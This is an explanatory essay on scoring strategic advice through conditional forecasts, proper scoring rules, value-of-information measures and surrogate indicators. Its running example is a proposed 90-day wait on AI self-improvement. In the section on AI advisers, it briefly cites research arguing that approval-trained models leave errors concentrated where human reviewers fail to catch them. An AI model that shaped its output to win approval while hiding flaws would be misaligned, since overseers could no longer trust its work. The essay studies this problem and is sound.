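# Turning strategic questions into conditional forecasts and decision markets that can be scored

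## What makes strategic advice hard to score?

A strategic question asks which course of action to take when the results will come late, depend on many other things, and be visible only for the option chosen. Examples include whether a firm should enter a new market and whether a government should regulate a new technology. People answer these questions with advice, which they rarely go back to score. Forecasts are easier to score because a forecaster gives a probability for a stated event, and anyone can compute how good the forecast was once it's clear whether the event happened. Decision-makers mostly want to know what would follow from each option, so some economists and forecasters propose replacing part of the advice with forecasts of each option's results, or with markets in which people bet on them, and keeping score.

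The example from here on is whether a government should make AI developers wait 90 days before a much stronger new model may help build its successor. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a rule of this kind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that the work of preventing harm can keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to make the next models better. The limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has begun with 14 days for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

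### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Suppose an adviser recommends the 90-day wait and a government imposes it. The government cares whether powerful AI turns out safe, which may take decades to become clear. By then the adviser will have given much more advice without being able to learn from how this recommendation turned out. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes strategic choices in general as resting on assessments "that cannot be validated until long after the moment of choice".

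Even seeing the outcome would not settle the dispute, because history runs only once. If no disaster follows the wait, the wait may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. The dispute is over the causal effect of the wait, which nobody can observe for a single decision. Precise estimates do not remove this difficulty. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. These figures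 help in judging whether the wait would provide enough time. But each is a difference between what happens with the wait and what happens without it, and we will only ever observe one of the two.

Even the outcome that people do see is only limited evidence of whether the advice was right, because it depends partly on chance. Say the adviser believes that the wait would cut the risk of a serious accident over the next decade from 10% to 5%, while a critic believes it would leave the risk at 10%. The government imposes the wait, and ten years pass without an accident. The adviser gave that result a probability of 95% and the critic gave it 90%, so an onlooker who initially thought each equally likely to be right should now be about 51% confident in the adviser's view. An accident would have been stronger evidence, but the onlooker should still have given the adviser a one-in-three chance of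 being right.

The usual way to separate skill from luck is to score many similar judgements. A weather forecaster faces hundreds of similar days a year, but a government decides on a waiting period for self-improving AI once or twice, with no close precedent. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing strategic judgements that are numerous and resolve quickly. They had 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of AI models judge which of thirty technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money, then compared the rankings with the sums raised. Human rankings correlated with the results at between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the best AI model reached 0.74. Some kinds of foresight can therefore be scored, but picking winners among crowdfunding campaigns is very different from deciding on a law, and the tournament does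 not show whether the skill carries over.

Advisers also make their advice hard to score by wording it vaguely. One might write in a memo on the wait that "this would probably slow the race". "Probably" could mean 55% or 95%, "slow" could mean by a week or a decade, and "the race" could mean rivalry among American companies or between the United States and China. With no date given either, the writer can claim to have been right whatever happens. Public argument about the real proposal is often just as vague. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's claim, in his September essay, that with an extra year or two "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Even "wait 90 days" is imprecise. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a similar rule, annawang (2026) points out that the rule's drafters must decide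 what the wait blocks (public release, use inside the company, or further training) and when the clock starts. She proposes forbidding any internal use beyond safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor.

### Statements that can be scored

Unlike the memo's sentence, this one could be scored: "If a US law requiring the 90-day wait is in force on 1 July 2027, there is a 70% probability that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will together release fewer new models to paying customers in the following twelve months than in the twelve months before." It is much narrower, and a count of releases may be a poor measure of any race. But if the law is in force, somebody can check the forecast on 1 July 2028 by counting the releases. Forecasters say that such a question resolves, meaning that it receives a definite answer by a rule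 fixed in advance. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task so that a question about an event must have a resolution criterion and a resolution date. The survey leaves out "narrative commentary without a scorable forecast", which would exclude most strategy memos.

The most common way to score a forecast after its question resolves is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

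The square matters, because it removes the temptation to shade a forecast. Take someone who believes that an event is 70% likely. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting a bolder 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and retreating to a cautious 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, for a belief q and a report p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

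The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero only when the report equals the belief, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking formulas lack it. If the score were the absolute difference between probability and result, without the square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Lower scores are better, so the rule would reward exaggerated confidence.

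The guarantee holds on average, not in every case. If 70% is the right probability, a forecaster who exaggerates to 90% scores better than an honest one whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. The honest forecaster therefore has only a 30% chance of scoring better on a single question, but about a 97% chance of scoring better overall on 80 unrelated questions of the same sort. This is the problem of luck again, and it is why a score for a memo with only one forecast would be nearly worthless.

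A prediction market produces a similar number through trade. Participants buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 60 cents, someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and such purchases push the price up. Observers read the price as a probability, but only roughly, because fees, thin trading and traders' attitudes to risk also affect it. A decision market is a set of these markets, one for each option, whose prices inform or determine which option is chosen.

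To compare options, a decision-maker needs the probability of an outcome under each option. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event, such as a decision, occurs. The forecasting platform Metaculus collects these forecasts in pairs. Forecasters predict a "child" question once assuming that a "parent" question resolves yes and once assuming that it resolves no. In its worked example, the parent question is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing will reach a 5% market share, and the child question is about a fall in the value of Google's owner, Alphabet. Two people might both give Bing a 20% chance of reaching that share and the fall a 30% chance. One might think the events are unrelated and answer 30% in both cases, while the other might think Bing's success would be ruinous for Alphabet and answer 90% if Bing reaches 5% and 15% if it does not. Both pairs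 of answers average to 30% when weighted by Bing's chances, so the unconditional forecasts alone would not reveal the disagreement.

Only one forecast in such a pair can be scored, because only one of the two conditions occurs. A conditional forecast also doesn't, by itself, estimate a causal effect. A government might impose the 90-day wait only after a frightening incident, and the forecast would then reflect the incident as well as the wait.

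### Cheap advice from AI systems

The obstacles to scoring strategic advice are old, but AI has made such advice easy to produce. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (2026), Levina describes executives turning to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, for polished recommendations "in seconds". Levina reports that, across thousands of simulations, leading models almost uniformly picked the same fashionable strategies whatever the context. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing AI systems virtually all the work of building their successors, along with strategic decisions, and concludes that they would need sound judgement "even in domains with poor or non-existent feedback loops".

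Advice that is easy to produce can do harm if readers can't tell good advice from the merely plausible, and the evidence suggests they may struggle to. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) took research ideas that experts had scored on paper, some from human researchers and some from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It randomly assigned them to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying one out. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas led by 5.4 to 4.6 on paper but trailed by 3.4 to 4.0 after execution, though the later difference could be due to chance. The more relevant result here is that the scores on paper barely correlated with the later ones (−0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas). With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, the study could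 have missed a moderate correlation, and the AI model is an old one. Still, the reviewers were specialists judging three-month projects in their own field, which should be easier than judging a national policy.

Results from other kinds of work support the same conclusion. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. A review, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), cites an experiment in which participants accepted more than half of incorrect AI solutions as correct. One participant in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) said they did not understand the AI's output, adding "but I will keep reading".

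*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are concentrated where people are least likely to catch them. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but much strategic advice also fits its category of "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". The paper doesn't measure how much training hides errors in this way, and nobody knows how large the effect is for strategy.

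Tests of AI advice often grade the text rather than the results of following it. *EuroExec* (2026) counts an executive decision task as solved when the answer receives a mean rubric score of at least 3.0 from experts and meets at least 60% of a checklist. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked raters whether a response was "likely to be effective", not whether anyone had followed it successfully. Such grades measure approval, and as Csaszar and colleagues observe, agreement between a model and experts may only mean that they share biases.

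### From the question to the choice

Scoring an AI adviser, an AI system that gives strategic recommendations which people then weigh, therefore takes more than a probability at the foot of the memo. Someone has to build a chain from the strategic question to statements that resolve, and from those back to a decision. For the 90-day wait it might look like this:

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
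| Question | Should a government make developers wait 90 days before a much stronger new model may help build its successor? |
| Options | Impose the 90-day wait, impose a shorter one, or impose none |
| Outcomes | What the government ultimately cares about, such as whether people lose control of a powerful AI system before 2050 |
| Indicators | Nearer events that resolve and serve as evidence about those outcomes, such as whether a developer reports a dangerous flaw found during a wait by the end of 2028 |
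| Forecasts | A probability for each indicator, and where possible each outcome, conditional on each option |
| Score | Brier scores for the forecasts that resolve |
| Choice | A decision rule, the procedure that turns the forecasts for each option into a choice |

The government has to choose before any of these forecasts has a score. It can consult the adviser's record on earlier questions, but that record helps only to the extent that skill on those questions carries over to this one. Forecasts also cover only the options that someone has proposed. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but there will be no forecast about a cap unless someone first adds it to the list.

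## How is a strategic question turned into questions that resolve?

Forecasting sites have hundreds of questions about AI that will resolve, but a government would learn little about the 90-day wait from the answers to most of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested a procedure for finding more useful forecasting questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) name a final outcome, ask experts which events would change their minds about it, write rules for resolving questions about those events, collect conditional forecasts, and rank the questions by how much people expect to learn from the answers. They studied the risk that AI causes human extinction, working from May 2022 to October 2023.

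### From an outcome to indicators

The researchers defined their final outcome as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. A fixed threshold prevents disputes over how many survivors are compatible with extinction. AI counts as a proximate cause only if the event would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before it.

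The outcome chosen for the 90-day wait, that people lose control of a powerful AI system before 2050, also needs a rule for resolving it. The rule might require that an AI system keep running for 30 days while its developer and a national government try to shut it down. That would leave out subtler ways of losing control, and whoever picks the outcome decides much of what the forecasts can cover.

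FRI then interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts, mostly in AI safety or governance, and three were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Each gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a nearer date, such as 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best candidate, added detail, and said what the probability of extinction would be if it happened. They usually repeated this for two later dates, tracing one path of increasingly worrying signs. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how the probability of the final outcome changes depending on whether each event happens. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

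FRI used its funders and its own networks to find the 21 experts it interviewed, and 13 of them put the risk of extinction above 10%. They were not a cross-section of opinion, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous might have named quite different events.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a route that starts from the issue instead of from an expert's change of mind. The initiative runs a public forecasting site at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Its staff split a strategic issue into "drivers" that influence it, split those further if necessary, and look for "signals", the events or measurements that show how a driver is moving. Forecasters then answer questions about the signals. The idea goes back partly to Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who wanted to combine forecasting with scenario planning. They proposed clusters of questions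 that would give "early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge". For the 90-day wait, a cluster might look like this:

| Driver | Signal | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether testing finds flaws in time | Severe flaws found during waits | Will the agency's public register list a severe flaw that a developer found during a wait, by 31 December 2028? |
| Whether developers comply | Penalties for early use | Will the agency fine a developer for using a model before its wait ended, by the same date? |
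| Whether rivals abroad catch up | Relative performance of models | Will a model from a company outside the law's reach lead a named benchmark on that date? |

The questions about flaws and fines could help a government monitor the wait, but not compare it with having no wait, because without the law there would be no register and no fines. Forecasters could answer the question about foreign models under both options, so a cluster meant to inform the choice between them needs more questions like it.

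Once the forecasts are in, RAND's staff combine them in a step they call recomposition. Managers, analysts and subject experts judge how the forecasts bear on the whole issue and present the result as a dashboard, a summary or an index. The description gives no formula for this, so two analysts could give opposite advice based on the same forecasts. A conditional tree takes more work, but it makes people state as probabilities what recomposition may leave to judgement.

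### Writing the rule

Few of the experts' ideas could resolve as they stood. FRI's question writers drafted several versions of each, considering how a version might wrongly resolve yes or no, how easily someone could settle it, and how much effort forecasting it would take. They also adjusted thresholds to keep the answer uncertain, since people learn little from the answer to a question they were already sure about.

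One expert had suggested a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their own lives in some important administrative domain, for example by putting them on a blacklist. It would do significant harm, and the response would be inadequate. The writers named this "administrative disempowerment". Their question resolves yes if, before 2030, AI systems in some country do any of the following:

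- keep at least 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long;
- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months;
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months;
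- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from some type or area of housing or employment for a year.

This is far easier to resolve than the expert's idea, but it is also a different idea. For scale, the writers mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 on suspicion of financial crime. If each account belonged to a different person, that would be more than 1% of the British population. Had AI systems made those decisions, and had the freezes lasted a year, the question would have resolved yes because of fairly ordinary fraud control. But an AI system that wrongly refused medical treatment to a tenth of a country's people would not count, because medical care is not on the list.

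The published rule also drops the original condition that society respond inadequately, which may matter more than any of the thresholds. A frightening incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also provoke governments into making AI safer. Will Aldred raised this possibility in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with the warning shot as without it. The institute replied that in another of its studies, a group that overlapped heavily with these experts expected the risk to fall after escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage. Because the published rule includes cases in which society responds well, forecasters have to guess how common those would be, and two forecasters who agree about AI could still disagree about whether the warning shot raises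 or lowers the risk.

Thresholds can also change when a proposal is turned into a question. Another expert proposed that AI would be buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on its own. One way the finished question can resolve yes is if an executive of a company with at least $500 million in revenue states that AI systems do 40% of its purchasing autonomously.

The register question for the 90-day wait has the same weakness. Anyone could resolve it by checking the register, but the answer would depend on what the agency classes as "severe". A cautious agency would list more flaws than a lenient one overseeing identical models.

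### What an answer is worth

With the rules written, the next task is to find out which questions are worth forecasting. Suppose that an adviser, assuming the government imposes the wait, gives a 20% probability that people lose control of a powerful AI system before 2050. Call this outcome U. Let C be the event that the register lists a severe flaw by the end of 2028. The adviser gives C a 30% probability and would raise the estimate for U to 40% if it happened, on the grounds that developers were evidently building dangerous models. (All these numbers are invented.)

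The adviser has now also committed to a view about what it would mean if no such flaw appears, because the two cases must average to the original 20%:

0.20 = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × P(U | not C)

This gives P(U | not C) = 0.08 / 0.70 = 0.114. If the register is empty, the adviser should lower their estimate from 20% to about 11%.

Some sets of answers are impossible. If the adviser had said 80% instead of 40%, the chance of C and U both happening would be 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%, which is more than the chance of U happening at all. Even skilled forecasters often made this error at first. FRI's survey software checked for it and prompted people to revise their answers.

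The value of information is how much learning the answer should change the forecast of U, on average. One way to measure it is to square the change in each case and weight it by how likely that case is:

0.30 × (0.40 − 0.20)² + 0.70 × (0.114 − 0.20)² = 0.017

The most informative question would be U itself, since its answer would move the estimate to 0 or 1. The expected squared change would then be 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so the register question's value is about 11% of the maximum. The expected squared change is also the expected improvement in the adviser's Brier score. The adviser expects a score of 0.16 on U now and would expect 0.143 on average after learning whether C happened, an improvement of 0.017.

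The measure accounts for how likely the event is. Suppose another event had only a 1% chance of happening but would raise the estimate for U to 90%. By the same calculation, a question about it would achieve only 3% of the maximum, because it would almost certainly resolve no and the adviser would learn almost nothing.

McCaslin and colleagues use the same idea with a different measure of change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a forecast that moves from q to p, it is

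D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and their value of information is its expected value:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

They then divide by the highest value any question could have, which is the entropy of U, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where q is the original forecast. For the register question this gives 0.050 / 0.500, or about 10%, close to the 11% calculated using squares.

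Squared changes correspond to the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the logarithmic score, both of which are proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove that each measure equals the value of news in some decision problem, and that the absolute difference between the old and new probabilities does not equal it in any. When U is rare, the two measures can differ widely, because the logarithmic measure gives more weight to a probability that grows many times larger but stays small.

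Neither measure shows whether the answer would change what the government does. Suppose the government would lengthen the wait only if it put the risk above 30%. A severe flaw would raise its estimate to 40%, so it would act. If its threshold were 50%, it would leave the wait alone whatever the register listed, and the question would be worth nothing for that decision, although it would still score 11%. In Frankel and Kamenica's simplest case, news that moves the estimate across the threshold is worth the distance by which it overshoots, and any other news is worth zero. With the 30% threshold, the register question is worth 0.03, which is the 0.30 chance of a severe flaw times the overshoot of 0.10. That is 21% of the maximum, the 0.14 that learning U itself would be worth. Even then, the answer comes too late for the original decision and could only help decide whether to extend or repeal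 the wait.

### Better questions, according to eight forecasters

FRI's interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully. Eight superforecasters therefore judged each one in about a minute, and five people who knew the concerned experts' views well stood in for those experts. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts rated smaller random selections of these questions. The superforecasters were sceptical about the danger, putting the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, compared with the experts' 17%.

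For comparison, the researchers took ten AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold, chosen mainly for how many people took part. The superforecasters rated these and 13 of the interview questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in forty). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence against chance was weaker (p = .10). The best interview question scored 6.34% of the maximum and the best platform question 0.28%. A Manifold question about AI movies scored 0.00%, although it had attracted 1,023 traders.

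| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human aims, by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
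| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment, by mid-2027 | Platforms | 0.28% | not asked |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence, by 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |

As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't surprising that questions designed to be informative beat questions that were merely popular. In a harder test, good question writers would have aimed for informative questions without the interviews. The existing comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the interviews and how much from aiming for informative questions.

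The top scores are also fragile. For administrative disempowerment, one superforecaster thought the event 0.5% likely but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's answers scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The same answers would have scored about 5% on a measure that uses squared changes. The top question overall also ranked first because of a single strong opinion. After correction for the number of comparisons, no individual question scored significantly higher than any other.

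It is also unclear whether the result holds for people who are more worried about AI, because the headline comparison uses only the sceptics' ratings. The experts rated just two of the platform questions, and one of them, on human-level AI, ranked third among the 13 questions they saw. The second most informative 2030 question for the experts was one that the researchers had picked at random, as a check, from the bottom half of the initial screening. The screening had probably removed other questions that the experts would have found useful.

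Even good questions may leave most of an argument unresolved. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related FRI study in which the median pair of people who disagreed about the danger were 22.7 percentage points apart. The researchers expected one of the best questions resolving by 2030 to close that gap by about 1.2 points. All these figures also depend on people predicting how they will change their minds. FRI suggests asking the forecasters again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they update as they said they would.

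A single question's score doesn't show how much it adds to the others, because one underlying problem could produce several warning signs. FRI therefore asked the superforecasters to consider all sixteen combinations of answers to four leading questions. On average, the seven who replied would multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 10.7 if all four warning signs appeared and by 0.3 if none did. But their starting estimate had risen to 0.94%, mainly because one forecaster had gone from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that events since the first survey, or thinking through the scenarios, may explain the change.

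All this took a lot of labour. Besides the interviews and the writing, rating 13 questions at 20 minutes each takes more than four hours per person. Experts were happy to suggest events but much less keen to forecast them. The researchers now recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. In the public Metaculus series *Conditional Trees* (2024), FRI invited anyone to forecast the final outcome, four of the indicators, and the outcome conditional on each indicator. By January 2025, 16 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* and together gave it a 7.9% chance. The superforecasters in the study had averaged 16% and the experts 37%.

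### Handing the work to AI agents

AI systems can already do part of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch in which AI agents with web access write forecasting questions and later resolve them. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents checked whether each question was worth asking, whether it was ambiguous, and whether an agent could find the answer. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. To resolve each question, three agents looked up the answer separately, and a different model settled any disagreement.

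A human forecaster then checked 100 of the questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions were too flawed to resolve or lacked the necessary data, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from 1.1% to 8.4%, and the system may be no better than Metaculus's human writers. The system resolved an estimated 4.9% of questions wrongly. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 8% as flawed and thought another 17% were trivial. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

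The agents had particular trouble with databases that require a search form, and with showing that an obscure event had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents found no reports of it and wrongly resolved the question as "no". Someone writing the register question for the 90-day wait could avoid these problems by requiring the agency to publish a plain list of severe flaws, with a dated statement when there are none.

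The same study offers some evidence that breaking a question into parts improves forecasts. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions each, and a model forecast these before answering the main question. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain could be luck, and the model may also have had slightly fresher news, because the research for the subquestions was done two days later.

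But writing and resolving questions are only two of the steps. FutureSearch's agents started from the news or a company forecast and did not rank questions by value of information for any distant outcome. The questions resolved within about three months, and Bosse and colleagues leave conditional questions to future work. An agency could have AI agents draft a thousand candidate questions about the 90-day wait in an afternoon, but it would still need credible conditional forecasts to know which were worth asking.

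## Can near-term indicators stand in for outcomes decades away?

An indicator can improve a forecast without showing which option to choose. A severe flaw listed in the register for the 90-day wait is a sign that AI is dangerous, but a government would not make AI safer by doing whatever keeps the register empty. To judge an option by its effect on an indicator, people need to know that options which improve the indicator also improve the outcome. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often want to know whether a treatment works before they can see how long patients live. They call an indicator that stands in for the final outcome a surrogate.

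### Irregular heartbeats and blood pressure

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems if their heartbeat is often irregular. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress irregular beats, so doctors could reasonably expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. After ten months on average, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs had died (63 of 755), compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo (26 of 743), according to Journal Watch (1991). The American College of Cardiology, in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), concludes that suppressing mild or symptomless irregular beats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

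*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate generally goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Blood pressure is a reliable surrogate for heart attacks and strokes. Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints* that a new blood-pressure drug only had to lower blood pressure, because completed trials had already shown that lowering it reduces both. Doctors had a plausible theory about the heart-rhythm drugs too, but no completed trial had shown that suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives.

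In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do. As *Informed decision-making* explains, it must help to predict the final outcome, and it must capture everything about the treatment that matters for that outcome. Once you know the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should tell you nothing more. For the 90-day wait, let A be the event that an AI system causes a serious accident by 2030, and U the event that people lose control of a powerful AI system before 2050. Prentice's criterion requires that

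P(U | A, wait) = P(U | A, no wait)

P(U | not A, wait) = P(U | not A, no wait)

With these invented numbers, the criterion fails:

| | No wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious accident by 2030 | 40% | 20% |
| Risk of losing control if there is an accident | 30% | 36% |
| Risk of losing control if there is none | 10% | 16% |
| Overall risk of losing control | 18% | 20% |

The wait halves the chance of an accident, which alone would cut the overall risk from 18% to 14%. But here it also lets a less careful foreign rival take the lead, which adds six percentage points whether or not there is an accident, so the overall risk rises to 20%.

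The criterion can fail even without such a side effect. Suppose some AI systems are harder to control than others, and nobody can observe this directly. An accident that happened despite the wait would then be a worse sign than one that happened without it. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for handling such hidden factors. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's criterion "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

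### Combining several indicators

A single indicator rarely captures every route from an action to its outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several in *The Surrogate Index* (2025). They use past cases in which both the short-term indicators and the final outcome are known to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the indicators. They then apply the formula to an experiment that has only short-term results. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for treated and untreated people.

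One of their examples is whether smaller classes help more pupils to finish high school. Suppose that in past data each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.6 points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 5, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

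The estimate is right only if three assumptions hold. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The measures must together meet Prentice's criterion. The link between the measures and the outcome must also be the same in the experiment as in the past cases, an assumption called comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a 1980s Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group, and had nine years of employment records. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues fitted their formula to 13,725 people in three other places, then checked how much of Riverside's early data they needed to reproduce that result.

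| Quarters of Riverside data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

GAIN's average effect so far is a misleading estimate of its long-term effect because most of the benefit came early and then faded. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies judge their own experiments, calls this kind of estimate an "autosurrogate" and notes that practitioners sometimes multiply it by a conversion factor.

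With six quarters of data, the index came close to the right answer seven and a half years early. But this was a fairly easy test, because those six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average and account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. With only one quarter of data, the index was further from the truth than the raw early effect.

Because the final results existed, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. Once they had six quarters of data, knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to their predictions, as Prentice's criterion requires. Comparability failed its test, because people in Riverside did about one point worse than people elsewhere with the same early results and background, but the difference was too small to distort the estimate much. These checks are impossible in a real application, where the final results don't exist yet. Most of the estimate's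 apparent precision comes from the assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, the six quarters of data would be compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, with any from −7.6 to +19.4.

The method has also worked in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index after only the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting customers by their short-term revenue did not detectably beat the status quo.

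### Strategy has no completed cases

Learning from data how accidents before 2030 relate to loss of control before 2050 would require a set of worlds that had already reached 2050. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compares surrogate estimates with the real long-run results of nine randomised trials in development economics, but there are no such trials for the control of powerful AI.

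Other technologies have histories to draw on, but they are hard to compare with AI. A World Bank blog post raises concerns about combining the short-term results of job training in Guatemala with employment records from Mexico. Inferring the future of AI from the history of nuclear power or aviation is much harder to justify.

Forecasters therefore have to use judgement to estimate the link between the indicator and the outcome. When the adviser in the earlier example says that a severe flaw on the register would raise the risk from 20% to 40%, those numbers take the place of the formula that Athey and colleagues fitted to data on 13,725 people. The forecast that the register will list a severe flaw by the end of 2028 can be given a Brier score at that point, but nothing that happens by then will show whether 40% was right.

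### How much of the dispute about AI would near-term questions settle?

Judgement may still be enough if people expect the indicators to narrow their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

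Discussion did little to close the gap. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

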